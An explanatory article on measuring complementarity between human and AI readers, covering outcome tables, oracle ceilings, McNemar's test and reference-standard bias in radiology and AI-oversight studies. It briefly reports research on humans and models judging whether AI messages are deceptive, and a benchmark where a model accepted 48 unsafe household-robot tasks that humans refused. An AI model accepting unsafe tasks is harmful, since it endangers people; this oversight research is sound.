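# Complementary errors of AI and human readers: analysing their disagreements and designing combined workflows

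## How two readers can err on different cases

Human-AI complementarity is the gain in accuracy from combining the judgements of a person and an AI system, compared with the better of the two alone. It is relevant wherever both can examine the same case and neither is reliable enough to settle it. For example, a radiologist and an image-reading program may check the same mammogram for cancer, or a human rater and a language model may both judge whether an action that another AI system proposes is safe. If the two err on the same cases, a second opinion adds cost and false reassurance. If they err on different cases, each could correct some of the other's mistakes, provided that someone can work out which of them to believe.

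Researchers who study human-AI pairs treat the person and the AI as two readers of the same material. They first record the initial human assessment, the judgement a person makes before seeing the AI's answer. The AI's answer can sway the person, and a judgement recorded only afterwards would hide over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong and one's own was, or would have been, right. The researchers then score both readers against a reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer. For a suspected tumour, this might be a biopsy or some years of follow-up. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out, complementarity can therefore be measured directly only in retrospect.

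### Four outcomes behind two accuracy figures

Every case that both readers have judged falls into one of four groups: both readers are right, both are wrong (a shared error), only the AI is right (AI-only-correct), or only the human is right (human-only-correct). Cases in the last two groups are discordant.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 700 (both right) | 60 (human-only-correct) | 760 |
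| **Human wrong** | 150 (AI-only-correct) | 90 (shared error) | 240 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The accuracy figures, 85% for the AI and 76% for the human, come from the margins of the table, and many tables have the same margins. At one extreme, the human's 760 correct cases could all be among the AI's 850. There would then be 90 cases that only the AI got right, 150 shared errors and no cases on which the human could help. At the other extreme, the two readers would share no errors, so at least one of them would be right on every case. Both would be right on 610 cases, only the AI on 240 and only the human on 150. The accuracy figures fix only the difference between the number of AI-only-correct cases and the number of human-only-correct cases, which is always 90.

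Clinical data also show that pairs of readers with similar accuracy can differ in how often they err on the same cases. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) assembled seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis unaided, saw an AI's answer, then made a final decision. In one, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans; their first answers were right in 76% of readings and the AI's in 80%. In another, medical professionals looked for inflammatory lesions in recordings from a capsule camera in the small bowel, and the figures were 78% and 81%. Despite these similar accuracies, only the human was right in 14% of the knee readings but 9% of the bowel readings, and both readers were wrong in 5% and 10% respectively. Both studies used a simulated AI, so the overlap may partly reflect how the researchers built it.

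### The oracle ceiling

The oracle ceiling is the accuracy a pair of readers would reach if an all-knowing chooser picked a correct reader whenever there was one. The pair would then be wrong only on cases that both readers get wrong. The invented example has 90 such cases, so the ceiling is 91%.

The same figure follows from either reader's score. The AI's 850 correct cases plus the 60 that only the human got right make 910, and so do the human's 760 plus the 150 that only the AI got right. The oracle thus gains 60 cases over the AI and 150 over the human. Because the AI is the better reader, the gain that counts is the 60 cases, or 6 percentage points. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, prove the general rule:

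ceiling − accuracy of the better reader = the smaller of the two discordant shares

The ceiling's margin over a strong AI therefore depends on how often the weaker reader alone is right. Cases that only the AI gets right do not increase that margin, however many there are.

Shi and colleagues collected judgements on 3,957 items relevant to overseeing AI systems, such as whether a model's message is deceptive, and took the most common answer of three online raters as the human answer. The human answers were right on 62.5% of the items, and those of Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7% and only the model on 15.5%, so always choosing the right answer when the two disagreed would give 78.0% accuracy. The team chose tasks that models find hard, so the room for improvement is probably larger than it would be on everyday material. Accuracy was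 also a poor guide to which partner would best complement Sonnet. On seven of the eight datasets, the human raters corrected more of its errors than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did, although the humans were less accurate overall than either model.

The ceiling in the invented example is only a theoretical limit. To beat the AI, a workflow needs a way to combine the two readers' answers, such as routing, which means choosing case by case whether the human's or the AI's answer stands. Suppose a router gives the human a batch of cases that includes 30 of the 60 that only the human gets right and 20 of the 150 that only the AI gets right. The net gain is 10 cases, which raises accuracy from 85% to 86%. If the batch had included 40 of the 150, accuracy would have fallen to 84%.

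Lucky guesses also raise the ceiling. If the cases in the example are yes/no questions and a coin toss replaces the human, the coin will be right on about half of the AI's 150 errors, and the ceiling will rise to about 92.5%, above the 91% for the actual human. No one could use the coin to improve on the AI, because a toss gives no indication of when to trust it. A high ceiling shows that the two readers err on different cases, but not whether any feature distinguishes those cases from the rest.

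### Lopsided in number, lopsided in kind

Discordance is asymmetric when it falls more often on one side than the other, which can happen in two ways. One is asymmetry in number, as with the 150 cases that only the AI got right and the 60 that only the human got right. The difference of 90 cases is exactly the difference between the two readers' total correct cases, so it shows which reader is more accurate but little else. A statistical test can assess whether a gap of that size could arise by chance.

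An asymmetry in kind means that the two groups contain different sorts of case. If the 1,000 cases were chest X-rays, the cases only the AI got right might be largely faint nodules that tired radiologists overlook, and the cases only the humans got right might be largely old scars that the AI mistakes for disease. This pattern would be far more useful than the totals, because a workflow designer could use it to decide which reader to give more weight on each sort of case. It can exist even when the two groups are the same size and the readers are equally accurate.

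SafeAgentBench, one of the datasets that Shi and colleagues used, shows both asymmetries. Judges decide whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. Among tasks with explicitly specified objects and actions, humans correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that humans accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that humans refused, while humans correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. In total, humans were right in 49 of these disagreements and Sonnet in 17. Anyone who acted on the total alone would side with the humans every time and get all 17 of the cases where Sonnet was right wrong.

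The value of a correction also depends on the kind of case. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes a retrospective analysis of the English breast screening programme in which the cancers that only the second of two human readers detected were smaller and of lower grade, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Finding these cancers early may help the patient, but it may also add to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. A count of correct answers cannot distinguish between these two outcomes.

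### Double reading and the broken leg

Doctors disagreed about how to read medical images long before AI. In the 1940s, researchers X-rayed the chests of some 1,200 people at a Veterans' Administration institution in the United States to find out which of four imaging techniques best detected tuberculosis. The results varied more between readers than between techniques. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) reports that five specialists read the same 1,256 films of the standard type and each picked out between 50 and 100 as suggesting tuberculosis. The specialists also disagreed with their own earlier readings. One reader initially missed 22% of the films that the same reader called positive some months later.

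As a remedy, researchers proposed double reading, in which a second reader interprets the film independently of the first. Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, attributes its slow uptake partly to the extra workload and to disputes over who was qualified to read. In the 1990s developers began to offer computer-aided detection as a cheaper substitute for the second radiologist, and Lysen sees today's proposals to use AI as a second reader as a continuation of that effort. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, European programmes have two people read each mammogram and a third decide when they disagree, whereas a single reader is the norm in the United States.

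That third reader's task is arbitration, which means deciding in live work which of two conflicting answers to act on. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, distinguish an arbiter, who examines the specific disagreement, from a "pseudo-arbiter", who reads the case without knowing of the dispute and whose report then decides it. Adjudication, which the same people may carry out, determines which reader was right for the purposes of a study, and it can use evidence that did not exist when the live decision had to be made. Yerushalmy adjudicated by group opinion, counting a person as positive if at least three of the five specialists had called the standard film positive.

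In the invented example, an arbiter would face 210 disagreements without knowing which 60 are the human's errors. The 90 shared errors would never reach the arbiter, because two readers who are both wrong on a yes/no question give the same answer. When a question has more than two possible answers, both readers can be wrong and still disagree, and an arbiter who can only choose between their answers will then be wrong either way.

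A second origin is the work of the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found the formulas generally better. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts a century of evidence for this finding, from parole studies in the 1920s to modern meta-analyses, but limits it to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Meehl also described an exception, which arises when a person knows a relevant fact that the formula lacks. A formula may give a high probability that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg will rightly predict that he will stay home.

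Campagner and colleagues turn the broken-leg case into a formal condition. The human must have a nonzero probability of recognising a disease that the algorithm misses, and a nonzero probability of clearing a healthy patient whom the algorithm flags. This condition is easy to meet, and the 60 cases that only the human got right would meet it if they included both kinds. But people also see exceptions where there are none. In the example, a person who trusted their own judgement at every disagreement would claim 210 exceptions and be right in 60 of them.

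### Why errors differ, and why they coincide

The broken leg illustrates a difference in information. A clinician may have spoken to the patient, while the AI has only the image. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) names such differences as one of two main sources of complementarity. The other is differences in capability between readers who have the same material. In a mathematical model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the more the human's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability within which an assisted human can outperform both the unaided human and the AI. Below that range the AI misleads the human more than it helps, and above it the AI does better alone.

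Capability depends partly on training and partly on attention. The studies of the 1950s that Lysen reviews found that radiologists had an affinity for particular types of lesion and "blind spots" for others, and that readers needed rest periods of different lengths before they could make out faint shadows. Software does not tire, so errors caused by fatigue are good candidates for correction by an AI.

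Readers can also see the same thing on a film but set different thresholds for calling it positive. Such thresholds probably explain some of the spread between 50 and 100 positive films; Lysen notes that researchers suspected an "optimistic" or "pessimistic" attitude in the reader. Two readers who differ only in threshold will disagree on every case that lies between their cut-offs. The reader with the higher threshold will be right about the healthy patients in that band, and the other will be right about the sick ones. Their errors therefore differ in kind, much like those on unsafe and safe robot tasks, even though neither reader knows anything the other does not. This disagreement also inflates the oracle ceiling, because a rule that uses only the two yes/no answers cannot tell the sick from the healthy within the band and can do no better than adopt one reader's threshold throughout.

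Other factors make errors coincide. In the example, readers whose errors were unrelated would both be wrong on about 36 cases (15% of 24% of 1,000), but the table has 90. This excess suggests error dependence, the extent to which two readers' errors coincide beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The most obvious cause is that some cases are hard for everyone, such as interval cancers, which are found between two screening rounds. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites reviews in which 20–25% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram. The reviewers knew that a cancer had followed, which makes a faint sign much easier to find, so the figure overstates what an ordinary reader could have caught.

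*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that a combined system can outperform both of its members even when both do worse on the same type of case. In its examples, this happens when the type of case affects one member's performance much more than the other's. In practice, the members' errors can still overlap too much. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions that the correlation between human and model errors must meet for a combination to help, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them across a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks.

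A less visible cause of shared errors is that many AI systems learn from answers people have supplied. If radiologists habitually overlook a certain sign, a program trained on their reports will tend to overlook it too. Shi and colleagues raise the same concern about language models, which may learn the errors of hurried human judges. When the reference standard also comes from human readers, these errors can go uncounted. Under Yerushalmy's majority rule, a case of tuberculosis that four of the five specialists missed on the standard film counted as healthy. If an AI had missed it too, the case would have gone in the "both right" cell of the table, and an AI that caught it would have been marked wrong.

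## Collecting paired judgements and deciding who was right

A four-way table of outcomes is only as reliable as the two sets of answers and the reference standard that researchers choose for it. In *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution*, Parpaleix, Parsy and colleagues (2023) built such a table from routine work at a French hospital. They took the reports that emergency physicians had written without AI on the X-rays of 1,772 patients in 2020, and ran a commercial image-reading program on the same X-rays. The reference standard was the radiologist's report, which a senior radiologist reviewed whenever it conflicted with the emergency physician's. By that standard, the physicians were right in 1,600 cases and the program in 1,561. Only the program was right in 155 cases, only the physicians in 194, and both were wrong in 17.

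### Pairing the answers

Both readers must judge the same cases, because accuracy figures from two different groups of patients cannot show whether the readers make mistakes on the same cases. Missing answers can break the pairing even when a study starts with one set of cases. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with the diagnoses doctors had made on the wards of a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Two of the models answered only about 65% of the cases, mainly because they accepted no more than 100 images at a time. If the unanswered cases had been the hard ones, those two models would have looked better than they were. The team therefore repeated the comparison on the 195 cases every model had answered, and the scores barely changed.

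The initial human assessment has to be recorded before the AI's answer appears. Old reports meet this condition if they predate the AI, as the French ones did. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, instead used 650 reports by radiologists who could see a nodule-finding program's output as they dictated. If the program marked a nodule that the radiologist would have missed, and the radiologist added it to the report, the case counts as agreement rather than as one where only the AI was correct. If the radiologist rejected a mark, the case still counts as a disagreement. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that agreement was so low that many radiologists probably did not rely on the program. They may be right, but the reports still cannot show how often the program would have caught something that an unaided radiologist missed.

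Researchers must also decide whether to give the two readers the same information. Using identical material isolates differences in ability, while giving each reader its usual material shows how the pair would perform in practice. In the French study, the physicians had the patient's full record and the program had only the X-rays, so a physician could be right without having read the image better. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to giving both readers the same information. Two experienced reviewers rated 128 studies of the industrial chemicals known as PFAS on eight possible sources of bias, such as poor selection of participants. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then rated the same studies using the reviewers' written guidance and the passages they had extracted. This design tests judgement alone, but it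 leaves humans to find the evidence. When the model had to find its own passages in the full papers, it matched the reviewers' consensus exactly in 74% of ratings, up from 65% with the reviewers' passages.

AI and human readers can also be given different information by accident. Bassett and colleagues discovered late in their study that they had given the models images of the radiology reports at a resolution too low for a person to read. When they reran every case using legible reports, the models' scores rose by about 6% on average. If they had missed the mistake, the effect of the illegible reports would have looked like a difference in ability.

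Researchers also need to fix the AI's cut-off before they see the results. Many image-reading programs produce a score, and a case counts as positive if its score is above the cut-off. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity, the share of sick patients the program flags, and reduces specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The choice therefore affects the number of discordant cases of both kinds, and researchers who make it after seeing the results can pick the cut-off that makes the AI look best. The program in the French study could also answer "doubt", which it did in 11.7% of cases, and the team counted these answers as positive. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US medical device regulator, the FDA, suggests reporting such results twice, once with the equivocal answers counted as positive and once with them counted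 as negative.

Language models often give a verdict without a score, but the researcher still has to decide what counts as a disagreement. The reviewers in the PFAS study could rate the risk of bias as low, probably low, probably high or high. GPT-5-mini differed from their consensus in 356 of 1,003 ratings if any difference counts, but in only about 85 if the two ratings must fall in opposite halves of the scale. The model was stricter in 327 of the 356, which suggests that many of the disagreements came from a different threshold and not from a different reading of the evidence. It gave the same rating in all five runs for only 62% of assessments, so Adam and colleagues had to choose which run to analyse, and they used the first.

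The last choice is which cases to sample. Consecutive cases show how often each outcome occurs in ordinary work, but they include few discordant cases where disease is rare. An enriched sample, with extra hard or disputed cases, contains more discordant cases but distorts the rates. Bassett and colleagues used 139 cases drawn largely at random and 161 on which the models and the ward doctors disagreed most. The doctors and all ten models scored lower on the disputed cases, and the drop was larger for the doctors than for nine of the models.

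Even the proportion of healthy people in a sample can affect measured agreement. In an example from the FDA, two tests give the same result for 95.9% of people. If the sample has four times as many healthy people and both tests perform exactly as before, they agree on 97.5%, but the new test confirms only 77% of the older test's positive results, down from 91%. Researchers can correct for such effects if they know how they drew the sample. For example, if they kept every disagreement but only one in four agreed cases, they should count each agreed case four times. If someone picked the cases by hand for their difficulty, there are no such weights, and the rates apply only to those cases.

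### Choosing a reference standard

The strongest reference standard is usually one that is independent of both readers. A later outcome, such as a cancer diagnosis within two years, can show that both were wrong. However, outcomes take time to collect and are often incomplete. In screening, women whom neither reader recalls for further tests may have no follow-up beyond the next routine mammogram. Outcomes can also mislead, because a tumour found two years later may not have been visible on the original image.

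A laboratory test, such as a biopsy or a culture, gives an answer sooner. But doctors seldom biopsy a patient whom no one suspects of being ill. If they biopsy only patients flagged by the human or the AI, the cancers that both readers missed go uncounted. In a guide for emergency physicians, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman list such partial verification among five main sources of bias in studies of diagnostic tests.

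For many questions the only available standard is a panel of experts. No single test can diagnose every illness seen on a general ward, so Bassett and colleagues asked pairs of senior specialists to diagnose each case. The two specialists first worked separately, then agreed on a diagnosis, and only afterwards saw what the ward doctors and one of the models had concluded. This order prevented either conclusion from influencing the panel's diagnosis. The FDA likewise recommends constructing a reference standard independently of the new test's results. However, this does not remove errors that the specialists share with the ward doctors.

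A panel is even weaker when it includes the people being tested. In the PFAS study, each reviewer's ratings fell in the same half of the scale as the consensus about 98% of the time, against 92% for GPT-5-mini. The two figures are hard to compare because the consensus came from the reviewers' own ratings.

At the extreme, the initial human assessment is the answer key, which is common when developers test a model on data that people have labelled. In the invented example of 1,000 yes/no cases, the human then scores 100% by definition. The AI scores 79%, because it gives the same answer as the human on the 700 cases both get right and the 90 both get wrong. Of its 210 apparent errors, 150 are cases where it was right and the human was wrong.

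### Why checking only the disagreements misleads

Sending only the disagreements to an expert makes adjudication less expensive but can bias the results. Developers of laboratory tests took a similar approach, called discrepant analysis. They compared a new test with an established but imperfect one, used a third test to settle the conflicts, and accepted every agreed result as correct. In *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (1996) objected to using this method to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia, arguing that it overstates sensitivity and specificity even when the third test is perfect. Lipman and Astles (1998) confirmed in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* that the bias usually favours the new test.

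In the invented example, the readers disagree on 210 cases and agree on 790, of which 90 are shared errors. Even if a perfect adjudicator settles the 210 disagreements, treating the other 790 as correct introduces bias because it counts the 90 shared errors as correct.

| Answer key | AI accuracy | Human accuracy | Shared errors | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference standard for all 1,000 cases | 85% | 76% | 90 | 91% |
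| Reference standard for the 210 disagreements only | 94% | 85% | 0 | 100% |
| Initial human assessment | 79% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The 90 shared errors now count as correct answers for both readers, so each reader's accuracy rises by 9 percentage points and the gap between them remains 9 points. The counts of discordant cases are still 150 and 60. McNemar's test, a significance test, uses only those two counts, so its result does not change.

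Checking only disagreements gives wrong values for almost everything else a workflow designer needs to know. The AI's error rate appears to be 6% when it is really 15%. Because the method cannot record a shared error on a yes/no question, the oracle ceiling is always 100% and any pair of readers looks perfectly complementary. Error dependence also changes direction. Two unrelated readers with error rates of 6% and 15% would share about 9 errors in 1,000 cases, so a count of zero suggests that these two avoid each other's mistakes. They actually share far more errors than chance would produce.

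The gap is preserved only under certain conditions, one of which is that it measures accuracy over all cases. Sensitivity is instead calculated over the number of sick people, which depends partly on the agreed cases that nobody checked. In an FDA example, 51 of 220 people are sick. The new test and the older one agree on 211 people, but both are wrong about seven of them, six of whom are sick. The new test actually detects 44 of the 51 sick people (86%), but discrepant analysis would credit it with 45 of 46 (98%) and would widen its lead in sensitivity over the older test from 7.8 to 8.7 percentage points.

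The gap is also preserved only if the agreement treated as the truth is between the two readers being compared. In the French X-ray study it was between the emergency physician and the radiologist, which favours the physician over the program. When both doctors missed a fracture that the program saw, the physician's answer counted as right and the program's as wrong. Of the 194 cases in which only the physician was supposedly right, the two doctors had agreed from the start in at least 176, so nobody re-examined them. Some of those may be cases in which only the program was right. The 17 shared errors are probably an undercount too, because a fracture that the physician, the radiologist and the program all missed would count as a correct answer for all three.

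Some statisticians have defended discrepant analysis as less bad than scoring a new test against an imperfect one, which usually makes the new test look worse than it is. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, show that the method always raises the estimates, but that either the raw or the raised figure may be closer to the truth. Finding out which requires checking some of the agreed cases. Following an earlier proposal by Meier, they suggest adjudicating a random sample of the agreed cases along with the disagreements, then scaling up the sample's results to all agreed cases. In their invented example of 3,000 specimens, 800 reference tests allocated this way estimate sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 tests on randomly chosen specimens.

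The same approach would solve the problem in the example of 1,000 cases. An adjudicator who checked all 210 disagreements and 200 of the 790 agreed cases would find about 23 shared errors among the 200. Scaling up to all 790 gives roughly 90 shared errors, plus or minus about 30. The AI's estimated accuracy would then be 85%, plus or minus 3 points, and the adjudicator would have checked 410 cases instead of 1,000. The FDA states that it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone, and asks for a check on at least some agreed cases.

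A more recent review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, also reports that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis, but researchers still use it. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested only 62 discrepant results, could not resolve 34 of them, and reported that agreement on positive samples had improved to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* took the safer course of investigating the discrepancies and publishing the findings without changing the performance figures.

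### What the adjudicator knows and may answer

An adjudicator who knows which answer came from the AI may favour a colleague, or be too generous to a system the study is meant to promote. Researchers usually guard against this by blinding the adjudicator, who sees the case, preferably records an independent judgement, and then sees the two answers unlabelled and in random order. Blinding is easy with a yes/no reading of an X-ray but harder with written reasons, because a language model's prose is often recognisable. Researchers can reduce each answer to a verdict and the evidence cited for it, though this discards some reasoning the adjudicator might have found useful.

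The adjudicator should also be free to decide that neither reader was right. When both are wrong, a forced choice sometimes counts the closer reader as correct. In the PFAS study, a subject expert re-judged the 85 ratings in which GPT-5-mini and the reviewers' consensus fell in opposite halves of the scale. The expert sided with the humans in 40, with the model in 26, and chose a rating between the two in 19. Asking the expert only which half of the scale was right would have produced 47 decisions for the humans and 38 for the model, hiding the 19 cases in which neither rating was quite right.

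Four published adjudications differ widely in their results, and also in what the adjudicators could see. The fourth, in *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), concerns factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions.

| Study | Cases adjudicated | What the adjudicators saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues | 85 of 1,007 risk-of-bias ratings | Both sets of reasons, without blinding | Humans right in 40, AI in 26, in between in 19 |
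| Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues | 546 of 650 chest CT scans | The AI output and the radiologist's report | Report upheld in all but 2 |
| Bassett and colleagues | 20 of 300 inpatient diagnoses | The models' and the expert panel's diagnoses | 9 of 10 models scored above the panel |
| Cecil and Freedman | 834 sections of chatbot text | The text, then comments from human annotators and an AI judge | About 90% of the AI judge's flags upheld |

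The CT result heavily favoured the radiologists. The program may well have been poor, but the study design also gave it little chance of being judged right. The radiologists had already seen its output, so any finding they accepted no longer counted as a disagreement. The adjudicator, a senior radiologist at the same institution, could see the finished report but had no biopsy or follow-up to check it against. The study also defined discrepancies broadly, including differences in the size, number or position of nodules too small to affect treatment, and 206 of the 546 scans involved nothing more serious.

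The expert in the PFAS study was not blinded either, but disagreed with the human consensus in 45 of 85 cases. This shows that the consensus was an unreliable reference standard where the model differed from it. These cases can't provide a corrected accuracy for either the model or the consensus, because nobody re-judged the 922 ratings where both fell in the same half of the scale. Adam and colleagues acknowledge this and did not recalculate their results.

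The inpatient study is the most direct test of an expert panel. The two most senior panels re-diagnosed the 20 cases, out of 300, on which the models and the original panel differed most. Scored against the senior diagnoses on a scale from 1 to 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 3.29, the original panel 2.57 and the ward doctors 2.25. The evidence is weak, since only two of the ten models beat the panel with more than 95% probability. The senior doctors also saw both sides' diagnoses, with no blinding reported, and three language models did the scoring. Because these were the most disputed cases, the result doesn't show how often the panel was wrong on the rest.

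Errors in the reference standard become a bigger problem as AI improves. If the standard is wrong on 30 cases in 1,000, an AI that never errs will score 97%, and all 30 of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the standard. Researchers who want to know what a strong AI gets wrong therefore have to recheck the standard first, starting with the cases where the AI disagrees with it.

Cecil and Freedman show how much such a re-examination can change an AI's measured performance. Their first annotators, a mixture of medical professionals, students and AI researchers, unanimously found an error in only six sections. OpenAI's GPT-5, acting as a judge, flagged five of the six, but it also flagged so many other sections that its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 2%. The researchers then sent adjudicators every section on which the annotators disagreed, together with 389 that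 only the judge had flagged. After adjudication, GPT-5's precision was 90%, because most of its apparent false alarms were errors that the annotators had missed.

As a safeguard, the adjudicators gave a first opinion on each section before they read any comments. Some medical experts who had initially seen no error changed their minds after reading the comments, and Cecil and Freedman caution that a persuasive but mistaken comment could have the same effect. About 900 sections that raised no suspicion never reached an adjudicator, so the count leaves out errors that everyone missed and makes the judge look better at finding errors than it is. When the researchers ran the same judge again without sending its new flags for adjudication, both its precision and the share of known errors it found fell, because part of its original score came from having helped to choose which sections the adjudicators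 would examine.

The adjudicators also agreed with each other less than a reference standard requires. Pairs of medical experts gave the same verdict on 92 of 114 sections, but in 90 of the 92 that verdict was "error". Two people who almost always say "error" will often agree by chance, and once the researchers allowed for this, agreement was close to the chance level. Pairs of fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, disagreed on a third of their sections. When they scored the judge, Cecil and Freedman left out the sections on which adjudicators disagreed. This is a reasonable way to get a clean answer key, but it probably removes some of the hardest cases, where a second reader would be most useful.

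## Testing whether the disagreements are lopsided

In the invented example, the AI alone was right on 150 cases and the human alone on 60. If the two readers were equally accurate, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be below one in a billion. For a split of 15 to 6, which has the same proportions but only 21 disagreements, the chance would be about 8%. McNemar's test, published in 1947, is the standard way to calculate these probabilities.

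### McNemar's test

If two readers are equally accurate in the long run, each reader is equally likely to be the correct one in a discordant case. Cases that both get right or both get wrong add the same amount to each reader's score, so they don't affect the difference between the scores. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives both common forms of the test from this model, and neither form depends on the number of these concordant cases.

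The exact form adds up binomial probabilities. With n discordant cases, of which k are on the smaller side,

P = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The chi-squared form is an approximation that is easier to calculate:

χ² = (AI-only-correct − human-only-correct)² ÷ (AI-only-correct + human-only-correct)

In the example, the statistic is 90² ÷ 210, or 38.6. If the readers were equally accurate, it would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

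A P-value does not show how large the difference in accuracy is. The same 210 discordant cases would give the same P-value if they came from 100,000 cases, where the difference would be 0.09 percentage points instead of 9. Researchers therefore also report the odds ratio of discordant cases and the difference in accuracy. The odds ratio is 150 ÷ 60, or 2.5, so when the two readers disagree on a yes/no question, the AI is right five times for every two times the human is. Its 95% confidence interval is about 1.9 to 3.4, based on a standard error of √(1/150 + 1/60) on the logarithmic scale. The difference in accuracy is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.2 to 11.8.

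Neither figure measures complementarity. The gap of 90 cases restates the difference in accuracy and stays the same however much the readers' errors overlap. The table keeps the accuracies at 85% and 76% and changes only the overlap.

| Overlap of errors | AI-only-correct | Human-only-correct | Shared errors | χ² | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 90 | 0 | 150 | 90.0 | 85% |
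| Invented example | 150 | 60 | 90 | 38.6 | 91% |
| None | 240 | 150 | 0 | 20.8 | 100% |

The test gives its strongest result when the human is never right where the AI is wrong. If each reader alone is right on 100 of 1,000 cases, χ² is zero, yet an oracle that always chose the correct reader would score 10 points higher than either. A significant result therefore identifies the more accurate reader, but a workflow designer also needs the number of cases that only the less accurate reader got right.

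The result also depends on the accuracy of the reference standard. In the French X-ray study, only the physician was correct in 194 cases and only the program in 155, which gives a χ² of 4.4 and a P-value of 0.04. At least 176 of the 194 cases had not been re-examined, so errors in the standard could easily account for the difference of 39.

### Splitting the cases by the right answer

A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, missed disease and false alarms. Suppose the 1,000 cases are patients, 200 sick and 800 healthy, and the outcomes divide as follows.

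| | Both right | AI-only-correct | Human-only-correct | Both wrong | AI right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **200 sick** | 130 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 170 (85%) | 145 (72.5%) |
| **800 healthy** | 570 | 110 | 45 | 75 | 680 (85%) | 615 (76.9%) |

The percentages in the first row are the readers' sensitivities, and those in the second are their specificities. McNemar's test, applied to each pair separately, gives a χ² of 11.4 for the sick and 27.3 for the healthy, so the AI has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity.

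An arbiter in live work knows which reader raised the flag but not whether the patient is sick. The AI alone flags 85 patients, of whom 40 are sick and 45 healthy. The human alone flags 125, of whom 15 are sick and 110 healthy. A flag from the AI alone is right 47% of the time, and a flag from the human alone 12%. When only the AI flags a patient, the human is right slightly more often (45 cases to 40), although the AI is right more often across all disagreements (150 to 60). These counts also determine how well a workflow performs if it acts on a flag from either reader or only on flags from both.

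Two readers who differ only in their thresholds can also produce lopsided disagreements. Suppose the lenient reader flags everyone the strict reader flags, plus another 25 of the 200 sick patients and 120 of the 800 healthy ones. The lenient reader alone is right about the 25, and the strict reader alone is right about the 120. McNemar's test on all 1,000 patients gives a χ² of 62.2 in favour of the strict reader, although the two are equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

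The direction of that result depends on the mix of sick and healthy patients in the sample. Suppose the same share of each group falls in the band, but the sample has 800 sick and 200 healthy patients. Then only the lenient reader is right in about 100 cases, and only the strict reader is right in about 30, so the test strongly favours the lenient reader.

Splitting the cases by the right answer helps to expose a difference in cut-offs, because moving a cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or the reverse. The AI in the main example has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity, so a different cut-off cannot be the whole explanation. Another warning sign is that one reader almost never flags a case alone. In the household-robot tasks that Shi and colleagues used, the humans alone refused 63 tasks, 48 of them correctly, and Sonnet alone refused three. This looks much like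 a difference in cut-offs. If Sonnet were instructed to be more cautious, it might refuse many of those 48 tasks too, but it would probably also refuse more safe ones.

Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, asked whether an AI could replace one of the two human readers in double reading of retinal photographs. For age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, three specialists reading the same images called between 7.8% and 17.4% of them positive. The team ran McNemar's test separately on diseased and healthy images. Two of the three AI-human combinations were significantly more sensitive than the human readers alone, by 7.1 and 10.5 percentage points, but all three were less specific.

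Moving the AI's cut-off could produce changes of similar size. When the team raised the AI's target sensitivity from 95% to 99.5%, the sensitivity of one combination rose from 85.4% to 94.0% and its specificity fell from 99.2% to 96.7%. A comparison at one cut-off therefore cannot show how much of the gain in sensitivity came from better reading.

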